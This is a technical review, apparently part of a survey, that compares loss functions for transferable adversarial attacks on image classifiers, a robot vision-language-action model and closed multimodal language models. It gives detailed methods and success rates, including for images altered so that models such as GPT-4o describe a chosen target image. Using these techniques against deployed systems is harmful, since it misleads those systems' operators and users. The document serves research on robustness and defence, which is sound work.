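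FDA's advantage over an output loss is largest when the victim uses the surrogate's features for another task. Ganeshan and colleagues altered images using Inception-v3 and tested them on a captioning system whose image network was a copy of Inception-v3 trained for a further 2 million steps. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The score was 103.2 without an attack, 49.2 under MI-FGSM, which uses an output loss, and 4.9 under FDA. Pure noise scored 2.8, so FDA removed nearly all the useful information from the picture.

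The perturbation budget was only 8/255. However, the victim was closely related to the surrogate, and a caption depends on more than the correct class. Changing the predicted dog breed fools a classifier but may barely change a caption. The test is good evidence for attacking features when the victim reuses them, but weaker evidence about transfer to an unrelated classifier.

### Squared error against cosine distance

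The LTP and BIA experiments can be compared indirectly because both include CDA, use VGG-16 as a surrogate with a budget of 10/255, and have three victims in common. Their results are in different units, since one measures how many labels changed and the other measures accuracy. In every column of the table, lower numbers mean a better attack.

| Victim | CDA, labels unchanged (%) | Squared error, labels unchanged (%) | CDA, accuracy (%) | Cosine distance, accuracy (%) |
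|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 46.4 | 31.6 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 38.9 | 27.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 41.2 |

Squared error improved on CDA by a larger margin than cosine distance did on ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, but by a much smaller margin on Inception-v3. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the cosine gains. When Zhang and colleagues trained the generator five more times with different random seeds, accuracy on ResNet-152 stayed between 41.0% and 44.0%.

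The comparison is still too rough to show which works best. Accuracy should normally be lower than the share of unchanged labels, because some of those labels were wrong to begin with. But CDA's accuracy is higher on two of the three victim models, so CDA was probably stronger in the LTP experiments than in Zhang and colleagues' version.

The choice of layer may also have weakened the results for cosine distance. Zhang and colleagues wanted their attack, BIA, to work on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as birds, cars and aircraft, and found shallow and middle layers best for that. Deeper layers transferred better between ImageNet classifiers, which are the victims in the table. BIA was much stronger than CDA on the unfamiliar pictures. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, it cut the average accuracy of nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 29.2%, compared with 61.9% for CDA.

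Zhang and colleagues varied the layer, input normalisation, training images and random seed, but they used cosine distance throughout. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the distance measure from the effect of attacking features in itself.

### The surrogate can matter more than the distance

Wu and colleagues compared BIA, CDA and dSVA on twelve victim models: six convolutional networks, five vision transformers and one network of another type. When their results are averaged over the twelve, how well cosine distance works depends strongly on the surrogate. The first four cosine results are for BIA and the last three for dSVA.

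| Surrogate | Output loss, CDA (%) | Cosine distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| DenseNet-169 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 75.6 | 26.1 |
| DINO | – | 65.1 |
| MAE | – | 66.4 |
| DINO and MAE | – | 79.5 |

Cosine distance had a higher success rate than the output loss with two surrogates and a lower one with two others. With the transformer trained on labels, its success rate was almost 50 percentage points lower. Replacing that transformer with DINO or MAE, which have the same architecture but were trained without labels, raised cosine distance's success rate from 26% to about 65%. Using DINO and MAE together raised it to 79.5%.

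Part of this gain may come from the attention weights and the use of keys and queries, which BIA lacks. Even so, success tripled without a change in the distance measure. The result also fits Hu and colleagues' finding that cosine distance had a much larger advantage over Euclidean distance when the surrogate was CLIP than when it was a transformer trained to classify images.

dSVA's lead over the best output loss is small. CDA averaged 75.6% with the labelled transformer, and it beat dSVA on two of the victims, Swin-B and PiT-B.

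### The benchmark favours squared error

Wang and colleagues tested seven generators in their 2026 benchmark, and LTP had the highest average success of the seven, at 75.07%. The output-loss generator CDA reached 69.64% and dSVA 58.52%. The seven did not include BIA, so no two of them differ only in whether they use squared error or cosine distance.

These averages cover thirteen models, including ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate. dSVA does not use ResNet-50 as a surrogate, so ResNet-50 is an unseen model for dSVA. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 73.0% for LTP and 57.7% for dSVA.

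| Victims | Squared error, LTP (%) | Cosine distance, dSVA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 99.0 | 90.0 |
| Four vision transformers | 78.9 | 53.0 |
| Five defended systems | 52.7 | 42.1 |

The largest gap between LTP and dSVA is on NRP, a defence that tries to clean the image before classifying it. LTP succeeded 69.8% of the time there and dSVA 15.3%, which accounts for 4.5 points of the 15-point difference between their averages. dSVA did better on four of the twelve victims, including DiffPure, another cleaning defence, where it succeeded 46.9% of the time and LTP 26.0%.

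The benchmark may also understate dSVA. Wu and colleagues reported success rates of 81.7% on ResNet-50, 96.8% on VGG-16 and 81.4% on Visformer with a budget of 10/255. Wang and colleagues measured 68.0%, 90.3% and 66.1% on the same models with a budget of 16/255. A larger budget should make an attack stronger, so differences in the generator or in the victim models' training probably lowered the benchmark's scores.

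The benchmark is good evidence that a simple squared-error generator is hard to beat, but only weak evidence that squared error is a better distance, because dSVA also uses different surrogates, different internal features and attention weighting.

### Removing one distance at a time

Lu and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They removed the absolute-error term and the cosine-based contrastive term from their robot-patch loss one at a time, while keeping the parts that draw the model's attention to the patch and disrupt its processing of the instruction. They made the patch with OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, then tested it in simulation on fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA.

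The robot attempted four suites of tasks, with 100 trials in each. The table shows how often it completed its task, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Without a patch, the average completion rate was 97%.

| Feature terms in the loss | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 69 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 61.5 |
| Contrastive term only | 74 | 74 | 77 | 31 | 64.0 |
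| Absolute error only | 93 | 63 | 79 | 48 | 70.75 |
| Neither | 90 | 86 | 94 | 73 | 85.75 |

Compared with using neither term, absolute error alone lowered the robot's success by 15 points, and the contrastive term alone lowered it by almost 22. Using both lowered it by 24, so the contrastive term already achieves most of what absolute error achieves alone.

With 400 trials per version, chance alone produces some difference between any two averages. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

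$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{400}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{400}}$$

which is about 3.3 or 3.4 points for the first three rows of the table. A difference therefore has to exceed roughly 6.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing absolute error from the full attack | 2.5 | About 46% |
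| Removing the contrastive term from the full attack | 9.25 | About 0.5% |
| Contrastive term alone against absolute error alone | 6.75 | About 4% |

The full attack was clearly weaker only when the contrastive term was removed. A direct comparison of the two terms narrowly favours the contrastive one. The calculation also accounts only for chance variation in the trials. A second patch trained with the same loss might do better or worse, and Lu and colleagues report only one result for each version.

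The effect of removing the contrastive term varied widely between suites, which the averages don't show. Removing it weakened the attack on the spatial and long tasks, where the robot's success rose by 24 and 21 points, both well beyond chance. It made little difference on the goal tasks. On the object tasks it made the attack 11 points stronger, but with 100 trials a gap of that size could be luck.

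The contrastive term also does more than increase cosine distance. Lu and colleagues processed images in pairs, and for the first image of a pair the term is

$$\log\!\left(1+\exp\frac{\cos(z_1,z'_2)-\cos(z_1,z'_1)}{0.07}\right)$$

where $z_1$ is the first image's clean features, and $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are the features of the two images with the patch added. The attacker can increase it by making $z'_1$ less similar to $z_1$, as with cosine distance. They can also increase it by making the *other* patched image more similar to $z_1$, which cosine distance does not reward.

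The strength of the push also varies, growing as the two patched images become harder to tell apart. If the first image's similarity to its own clean version is 0.95 and the other image's is 0.5, the term pushes with only about 0.2% of its maximum strength. A plain cosine distance might therefore have done better or worse in the same attack.

Lu and colleagues also use the feature loss when they add the small perturbation that counteracts the patch during training. Removing either term from the loss therefore changes this perturbation too, so each version of the patch was trained against a different one.

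Their explanation is that absolute error mainly controls how far the features move, and the contrastive term controls the direction. If so, the result matches the experiments with guides, in which a large shift helped only if it pointed in a useful direction. The result also gives little support to the linear alignment argument they used to justify absolute error.

### What can be said for each distance

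**Squared error** is a sound default for a generator with a convolutional surrogate. In that setting it consistently beat output losses, and the benchmark's best generator uses it. It works there without careful feature weighting or any extra term, but none of these comparisons changed only the distance.

**Cosine distance** has the best direct evidence, from Hu and colleagues' tests on CLIP. The robot patch adds some support for an angle-based loss. The evidence is strongest for surrogates trained without class labels. BIA failed with an ordinary vision transformer, which is a reason to test the surrogate before relying on it.

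**Absolute error** can produce a transferable attack on its own, as the robot patch shows. There is no good evidence that adding it improves an attack that already has a cosine-based term. It is also unclear whether it transfers better than squared error, because the studies that varied the exponent measured success only on the surrogate, and their results disagreed.

TAP and FDA do not help to rank the three distances. TAP's compression and extra terms change the effect of maximising its Euclidean distance, and FDA does not measure a distance from the clean features.

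An experiment to settle which distance works best would take fairly little compute. LTP and BIA share a generator design, so a researcher could train that generator with each distance on the same surrogate, choosing the best layer for each on a stand-in victim. Zhang and colleagues' results had a standard deviation of about 1 to 2 points across repeated runs on most of the harder victims. If results with the other distances vary as little, five runs with each would be enough to distinguish a gap of about 3 points from chance.

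## Which distance works best for making one image pass for another?

For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Euclidean distance to a single image's features has performed worst. Losses that compare statistics of the attacked and target images' features do better. A loss based on a learned model of the whole target class does much better than either, but it takes far more preparation. In tests of models that handle both images and text, researchers now use cosine distance between whole-image features and add a term that matches parts of the images.

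### Matching a single image

In the Activation Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues minimised the Euclidean distance between the altered image's features and those of a single image of the target class. For ImageNet, they kept a library of 20 images per class and picked the target-class image whose features were furthest from those of the image under attack.

The attack worked well on CIFAR-10. Even with VGG-19 as the surrogate, a ResNet-50 victim predicted the target label 55.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% for MI-FGSM. On ImageNet, the attack did only slightly better than the output loss.

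Many of the ImageNet attacks failed even on the surrogate, DenseNet-121. The attacks succeeded on ResNet-50 for 2.6% of all images and for 8.6% of the images that DenseNet-121 assigned to the target class, so DenseNet-121 can have assigned at most about 30% of all images to that class. Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer of DenseNet-121 separated the ImageNet classes well. An attack could therefore move an image's features towards those of one aeroplane picture without reaching the region where most aeroplanes lie. The researchers suggested aiming at the centre of the class instead.

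### The objection about position

Gao, Cheng and colleagues raised a different objection in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*. Euclidean distance compares each position in a feature map only with the same position in the other image's map. If the original image has a cat on the left and the target image has a dog on the right, the attacker has to produce dog features on the right, although dog features on the left would fool a classifier just as well. Picking the furthest target image makes this worse, because it favours images whose objects are in a different place.

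A map with two positions and two features shows the problem. Let the target image have features $(1,0)$ on the left and $(0,1)$ on the right, and let the altered image have them swapped. The squared error is 4, the largest possible for two maps that each contain these two vectors. But the average feature vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both images, so the distance between the means is 0. Cosine distance doesn't avoid the problem, since it equals 1 whether the attacker flattens the map or compares it position by position.

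### Statistics that ignore position

Gao and colleagues treat the feature vectors at the $M$ positions as samples from a distribution and compare the two distributions. Their main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the altered image has vectors $s_1,\dots,s_M$ and the target image has $t_1,\dots,t_M$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j)+\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}k(t_i,t_j)-\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j)$$

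The kernel $k$ is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Each sum runs over all pairs of positions, so shuffling the positions changes nothing. Gao and colleagues tried three kernels:

- **Linear**, $k(s,t)=s\cdot t$. With this kernel, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is exactly the squared distance between the two average feature vectors.
- **Polynomial**, $k(s,t)=(s\cdot t)^2$. This compares the average product of every pair of features, which measures how strongly the two features occur together at the same position.
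- **Gaussian**, $k(s,t)=\exp(-\lVert s-t\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. This responds to any difference between the two distributions.

They also tested a loss that takes less compute because it doesn't compare pairs. It adds the distance between the channel means to the distance between the channel variances, where a channel is one feature measured at every position.

The next table compares three altered maps with the target map above. The first swaps the two features, the second blends them at both positions, and the third puts both on the left.

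| Altered map (left; right) | Squared error | Linear kernel | Mean and variance | Polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1); (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1); (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The linear kernel cannot distinguish any of these maps from the target. Adding the variances distinguishes the blend from the target but not the map with both features on the left, while the polynomial kernel distinguishes both. Gao and colleagues justify their method by saying that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but of their three kernels, this is true only of the Gaussian.

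A distance that ignores position has a drawback too, because it could give a perfect score to an image with the target's parts in a scrambled order. The risk is smaller in deep layers, where the features at each position already describe a large surrounding region.

### What the statistics did for transfer

Gao and colleagues took five ImageNet images from each of the 1,000 classes, all of which their four networks classified correctly. They gave each image a random target class and used each network in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other three. Each attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of about 18/255. Every feature attack used the same momentum update as MI-FGSM, which served as the output-loss baseline. The table shows targeted success for two pairs of networks and the average over all 12.

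| Loss | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 (%) | Average of 12 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss | 2.44 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.78 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.42 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Linear kernel | 4.40 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Mean and variance | 4.22 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Polynomial kernel | 6.08 | 1.00 | 2.41 |

The polynomial kernel outperformed Euclidean distance on all 12 pairs, and its average success rate was more than three times as high. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it also outperformed both Euclidean distance and the output loss when Gao and colleagues replaced the momentum update with each of three other update rules. Euclidean distance did worse than the output loss on every pair, including DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, where it had done slightly better in the 2019 experiments.

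VGG-19 was the exception, because with it as the surrogate the output loss narrowly beat the polynomial kernel on all three victims. On DenseNet-121 the difference was 58 images against 50, which could easily be chance. The output loss also got VGG-19 itself to assign more images to the target class. But among the images that VGG-19 assigned to that class, 1.87% of those made with the polynomial kernel transferred to DenseNet-121, compared with 1.17% of those made with the output loss.

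Position cannot fully explain these results. The Gaussian kernel ignores position just as the others do, yet it barely improved on Euclidean distance and did worse on two pairs. The attacks also differed in more than their loss, because each used its own distance to pick the target image from the library. Two attacks on the same photograph could therefore have different targets, and Gao and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the loss.

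They did show that the polynomial kernel works best without a linear part. Adding a constant $c$ to the dot product gives

$$(s\cdot t+c)^2=(s\cdot t)^2+2c\,(s\cdot t)+c^2$$

so a larger $c$ mixes in more of the linear kernel. Success fell steadily as $c$ rose from 0 to about 1.3, then levelled off. How features occur together thus seems to be more useful to the attacker than their average strength.

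### Close and distant targets

Results for random targets don't show that some targets are much easier than others. Gao and colleagues ranked the classes by the model's confidence in each for the clean image, then made attacks on DenseNet-121 with targets at five ranks and tested them on ResNet-50.

| Rank of target class | Output loss (%) | Gaussian kernel (%) | Linear kernel (%) | Mean and variance (%) | Polynomial kernel (%) |
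|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 52.78 | 27.18 | 33.28 | 28.38 | 37.98 |
| 10th | 23.62 | 11.30 | 15.56 | 14.38 | 21.10 |
| 100th | 5.24 | 4.28 | 6.86 | 7.60 | 11.20 |
| 500th | 0.88 | 1.62 | 3.10 | 3.78 | 5.12 |
| 1000th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.74 |

The output loss is clearly best when the target is the second-ranked class, where Euclidean distance succeeds only about 19% of the time. From rank 100 onwards the polynomial kernel works best, and at the last rank it succeeds about eight times as often as the output loss. Gao and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps a small change is enough to move an image across the nearest class boundary into a similar class, such as another breed of dog, whereas an unrelated class requires features that the original image lacks.

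Targeted success rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method to choose targets. An attacker who can pick any convenient wrong label has little reason to use these feature losses.

### Aiming at a class instead of an image

The Feature Distribution Attack, from *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), replaces the target image with a target class. The attacker first trains a small network for each class $c$ that takes the surrogate's features at layer $k$ and estimates $p(c\mid\phi_k(x))$, the probability that they come from an image of that class. The attacker then alters the image to raise this probability for the target class $y_g$.

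This loss rewards any features typical of the class, wherever the object is and whatever the individual picture looks like, instead of measuring the distance to a single point. It also draws on the whole ImageNet training set, while the Activation Attack uses one target picture at a time.

Two variants add a second term. One also lowers the probability of the original class $y$:

$$\max\;\lambda\,p(y_g\mid\phi_k(x'))-(1-\lambda)\,p(y\mid\phi_k(x')),\qquad \lambda=0.8$$

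The other rewards a large feature shift, measured relative to the length of the clean features:

$$\max\;p(y_g\mid\phi_k(x'))+\eta\,\frac{\lVert\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi_k(x)\rVert},\qquad \eta=10^{-6}$$

Such a small $\eta$ probably matters mainly late in the attack, when the small network is almost certain of the target class. Its own gradient then nearly vanishes, so the signed update can follow the second term.

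The table shows results for targets chosen at random from all 1,000 classes, with a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps. The first results column shows how often the victim gave any wrong answer, and the other columns show how often it gave the target label.

| Loss | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, any error (%) | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, target (%) | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, target (%) | ResNet-50 to VGG-19, target (%) |
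|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss with momentum | 45.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Class probability | 64.3 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Also lowers original class | 91.9 | 23.4 | 15.9 | 10.2 |
| Also rewards feature shift | 81.7 | 30.9 | 24.3 | 15.9 |

Using the class probability alone raised targeted success from 2.2% to 18.1%. Rewarding a feature shift added almost 13 more points, as expected if a longer shift helps once the direction is right. Lowering the original class's probability caused more errors overall but produced the chosen class less often.

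For the same two networks, Gao and colleagues' polynomial kernel reached 6.1% with a slightly larger budget and twice as many steps. The two studies used different images, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Knowing the class appears to help far more than choosing a better statistic for comparing two images.

Inkawhich and colleagues also trained these small networks on the victims' features to check whether the attack made those features resemble the target class. With DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack raised the target class's probability at some victim layers by as much as 80 points. With VGG-19, the largest rise was about 40 points, and average targeted success was only 2.3% in a smaller test on ten classes. Attacks on early layers made the early features resemble the target class, but the resemblance faded in later layers. These attacks caused many errors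 without producing the chosen label.

The drawback is that the attacker must first prepare one small network for each class at each layer, or 1,000 to cover ImageNet at a single layer. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that a real attacker may care about only a few classes, and their results for ten classes closely matched those for all 1,000.

### The 2026 benchmark

All these experiments compare feature losses with an output-loss attack run for only 10 or 20 steps. Wang and colleagues ran every iterative targeted attack in their benchmark for 300 steps. The table shows the surrogate, ResNet-50, separately from the 12 victim models.

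| Attack | What it changes | Surrogate (%) | 12 victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Feature Mixup | Mixes features of other images into the surrogate's | 99.1 | 32.4 |
| Logit Attack | Raises the target class's score directly | 57.2 | 11.2 |
| Logit Margin | Rescales the class scores before the loss | 56.5 | 11.0 |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | Strengthens target-class features and weakens the original's | 97.3 | 6.3 |
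| Poincaré distance with triplet loss | Compares class scores with the target label | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Perturbation Decay | Shrinks the feature shift during the attack | 14.2 | 0.6 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the simple Logit Attack transferred almost twice as often as feature-space fine-tuning. It also led in the published averages, which include the surrogate, by 14.8% to 13.3%. These results don't support their conclusion that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final scores. They also count the Poincaré attack as a feature method, although by their description it works on class scores. The Logit Attack fooled its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, which is low for a white-box attack with 300 steps, so the benchmark may understate its performance.

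Clean Feature Mixup performs far better than the other attacks. Its advantage comes from randomly blending features from unrelated clean images into those of the altered image, not from a new distance. The blending stops the attack from relying on fragile details of the surrogate. Even so, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on four of the five defended victim models.

Perturbation Decay was among the stronger feature attacks when any wrong answer counted, but it collapsed in targeted tests, so success in untargeted attacks does not guarantee success in targeted ones. The benchmark's targeted tests include neither the Activation Attack nor any of Gao and colleagues' statistics, so they cannot show how a well-chosen distance would compare with 300 steps of the Logit Attack.

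### Matching images in multimodal models

Since 2025, much of the work on targeted transfer has moved from classifiers to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker tries to alter an image so that the model describes a different one, the target image. To measure success, researchers usually have the attacked model caption both the altered image and the target image, then have a language model judge whether the two captions describe the same subject. Success rates measured this way are not comparable with those for ImageNet labels.

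*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses cosine similarity between embeddings, single vectors that each summarise an image or a crop of it. An embedding has no grid of positions, so objects in the two images don't have to line up as they do with Euclidean distance on a feature map.

Position still affects the gradient. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that two random crops of the same image give gradients with almost no similarity, because a vision transformer's gradients are very sensitive to small shifts. Its method improves the cropping but keeps cosine similarity, so its gains don't show which distance works best.

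A single embedding also loses detail. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, kept the cosine term for the whole image and added a term for its parts. They group each image's patch features into $K$ clusters and represent each cluster by its centre. If the altered image has centres $a_i$ and the target image has centres $b_j$, the new term is the cost of the cheapest matching between them:

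$$\min_{P_{ij}\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac1K,\;\;\sum_i P_{ij}=\frac1K$$

This is an optimal transport problem. $P_{ij}$ is the share of the total that cluster $i$ sends to cluster $j$, and the constraints make every cluster send and receive an equal share. For the swapped two-position map, the optimal plan matches left with right, so the distance is 0. For the blended map, the distance is 0.29. Optimal transport therefore doesn't depend on position, like the linear kernel, but it still gives a nonzero distance when distinct parts have merged.

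The first evidence for the transport term was weak. In a test on 100 images, the full attack succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude 3.5, compared with 76% and 12% without the term. But the full attack also retried with five clusters whenever an attempt with three failed. With the transport term and no retry, the success rates were also 76% and 12%, so the term did not measurably improve the first attempt.

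Jia and colleagues reported a lead over M-Attack of almost 15 points on GPT-4o. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), whose own attack adds frequency regularisation to the alignment, also found a smaller lead, of 2 to 4 points on three newer closed models.

### Relaxing the match

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence with a revised attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They argue that ordinary optimal transport forces bad matches. If the original picture has a patch of sky and the target has none, the method must still match the whole patch to something in the target, and the attacker wastes effort on a resemblance that may exist only in the surrogate.

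Unbalanced transport replaces the strict constraints with penalties, so a cluster can send less than its share. The adaptive version weakens the penalty for clusters whose best match is poor. The table shows average success with each version of the term, on 100 pairs of images per victim. The attack did not retry, and everything else stayed the same.

| Local term | Six commercial models (%) | Three of the six (%) |
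|---|---|---|
| None, whole-image cosine only | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| Balanced transport | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Plain unbalanced transport | – | 82.0 |
| Adaptive unbalanced transport | 85.5 | 86.0 |

Adding balanced transport raised success by 12 points and helped on all six models. This is good evidence that matching parts of the image improves on a whole-image cosine loss. Simply relaxing the constraints did not help.

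The adaptive version's further gain of 4.3 points is less certain. Jia and colleagues chose ten clusters by testing different numbers on the same six victim models, which a real transfer attacker could not do. The adaptive version succeeded 82.2% of the time with six clusters and 79.3% with eight, about the same as balanced transport with ten. The 100 pairs also seem to have been easier than average, since the full attack succeeded only 75.0% of the time on a larger set of 1,000.

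They also prove that, under certain conditions, balanced transport moves the victim closer to the target than uniform matching, which pairs each cluster in one set equally with every cluster in the other. Uniform matching resembles the linear kernel, because the average cosine over all pairs equals the dot product of the two sets' average directions. The proof assumes that each cluster's true counterpart is closer than any other cluster by some margin. With ten clusters and the settings they used, that margin must exceed about 0.26 in cosine distance.

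The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that bringing true counterparts together in the surrogate helps the attack on the victim, while bringing false ones together helps less or does harm. It therefore assumes most of what a theory of transfer would need to explain. The proof also does not cover the adaptive version.

The ablations of both versions of the attack add, remove or relax terms but always use cosine distance, so they don't compare it with any other measure. For the whole-image term, squared error on normalised embeddings would be equivalent to cosine. The choice of measure could matter more for the clusters, because their centres differ in length as well as direction.

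## Should some features count for more than others?

Giving some features more weight than others helps in most tests, but the benefit depends on how the attacker decides which features matter. On Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, the two best attacks that weight features this way fool unseen models about twice as often as a momentum attack that uses an output loss. The feature-weighting attack that most of the others build on barely beats the momentum attack.

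Squared error, absolute error and cosine distance can all reward a change that makes the object easier to recognise. FDA dealt with this crudely, by treating the most active features as evidence for the current prediction. Later attacks use the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each feature, which shows whether the feature raises or lowers that score, and how strongly.

### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

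Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack, FIA, that works in three steps:

1. The attacker makes 30 copies of the clean image and blanks out each pixel of each copy with probability 0.3.
2. For every copy, they compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the features at a middle layer. They add up the 30 gradients and scale the total to length 1, which gives one weight per feature.
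3. Starting from the clean image, they use the usual momentum update to lower the weighted sum of the features. The weights stay fixed throughout.

In symbols, if $M_n$ is the $n$th random mask and $f_y$ is the surrogate's score for the correct class, the attack solves

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; w\cdot\phi_k(x'),\qquad w=\frac1C\sum_{n=1}^{30}\frac{\partial f_y(x\odot M_n)}{\partial \phi_k}$$

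where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $C$ is the length of the sum.

The masks are meant to remove weights that are specific to the surrogate. Blanking out scattered pixels changes fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture. If a feature's gradient is 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 in four masked copies, its average is 0.8. If another's is 0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, its average is 0, even though the feature would look important in any single copy. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect the steady gradients to belong to the object and to be similar in other models.

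Suppose the clean features are $(5,4,1)$ and the weights are $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$. The first feature supports the correct class, the second has no effect on it and the third counts against it. The weighted sum starts at 3.4, and the attacker wants to lower it.

| Altered features | Squared error | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 3) | 8 | 0.6 |
| (3, 4, 1) | 4 | 1.8 |
| (5, 9, 1) | 25 | 3.4 |
| (8, 4, 1) | 9 | 5.8 |

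Squared error is highest for $(5,9,1)$, which changes only the irrelevant feature. It is also higher for $(8,4,1)$ than for $(3,4,3)$, although $(8,4,1)$ strengthens the evidence for the correct class. The weighted sum ranks $(3,4,3)$ first and $(8,4,1)$ last.

Most of the correction comes from the signs of the weights. If the attacker kept squared error and multiplied each squared change by the size of its weight, ignoring its sign, $(8,4,1)$ would score 7.2 and $(3,4,3)$ would score 5.6.

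Lowering the weighted sum $w\cdot\phi_k(x')$ is the same as maximising the dot product of the feature shift $\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x)$ with $-w$, because $w\cdot\phi_k(x)$ is fixed. FIA is therefore ILA's second stage with a guide made from averaged gradients instead of an earlier attack.

### How much the weights add

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared FIA with FDA and with plain Euclidean distance, using the same layer for all three. Each attack had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 10 steps. For each surrogate, the table gives their average result over six undefended victims.

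| Surrogate | Output loss, MI-FGSM (%) | Euclidean distance (%) | FDA (%) | FIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 96.0 |

FIA beat Euclidean distance by 17 to 30 points. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Euclidean distance did worse than the output loss, but FIA did better than both. TAP had also done worse than the output loss against one of its victim models in 2018.

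They also ran an ablation with three losses: absolute error, a weighted sum using the gradient of the clean image alone, and the full method. The full method did best by a large margin in every case. So a single gradient is a much poorer guide than the averaged one to which features other models share. The comparison with absolute error is harder to interpret, because an attack with that loss cannot start at the clean image.

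FIA has settings that a real attacker would have to guess. Blanking out 20% to 30% of the pixels worked best against ordinary models and about 10% worked best against adversarially trained ones, so the researchers used a different value for each group. They also chose which layer to use in each surrogate by looking at the results.

### Different images, different weights

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that a gradient can be close to zero for a feature the model relies on heavily. Suppose the class score equals a feature's value up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the feature's value is 3. The gradient is 0 because a small change in the feature doesn't affect the score, but setting the feature to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

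Their remedy is to brighten the image gradually from black and average the gradient along the way. If the feature rises evenly from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the feature's total change of 3 gives 1, the full score. This product, called the feature's attribution, is the share of the score assigned to the feature.

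For a real network, computing attributions exactly would take a separate gradient for every feature. Zhang, Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that two quantities are uncorrelated along the path: how strongly the score responds to a feature, and how fast the feature itself is changing. The average of their product is then the product of their averages, and 30 gradients are enough. The attack minimises

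$$\sum_i a_i\,\big(\phi_k(x')_i-\phi_k(0)_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the averaged gradient and $\phi_k(0)$ holds the features of a black image. Those features never change during the attack, so subtracting them has no effect on the update. In its main tests, Neuron Attribution is thus FIA with gradients averaged over dimmed copies instead of masked ones.

With each of four surrogates in turn, it raised the average transfer success rate from FIA's 78.4% to 81.4% on undefended networks, and from 44.2% to 54.8% on five adversarially trained networks.

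Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the largest attributions deserve extra emphasis. They applied functions that exaggerate large values, such as squares, and functions that compress them, such as logarithms, but leaving the attributions unchanged worked best. Giving positive and negative attributions equal weight also worked best, which means that strengthening evidence against the correct class was as useful as removing evidence for it. They generated the adversarial images for these tests on Inception-v3 only.

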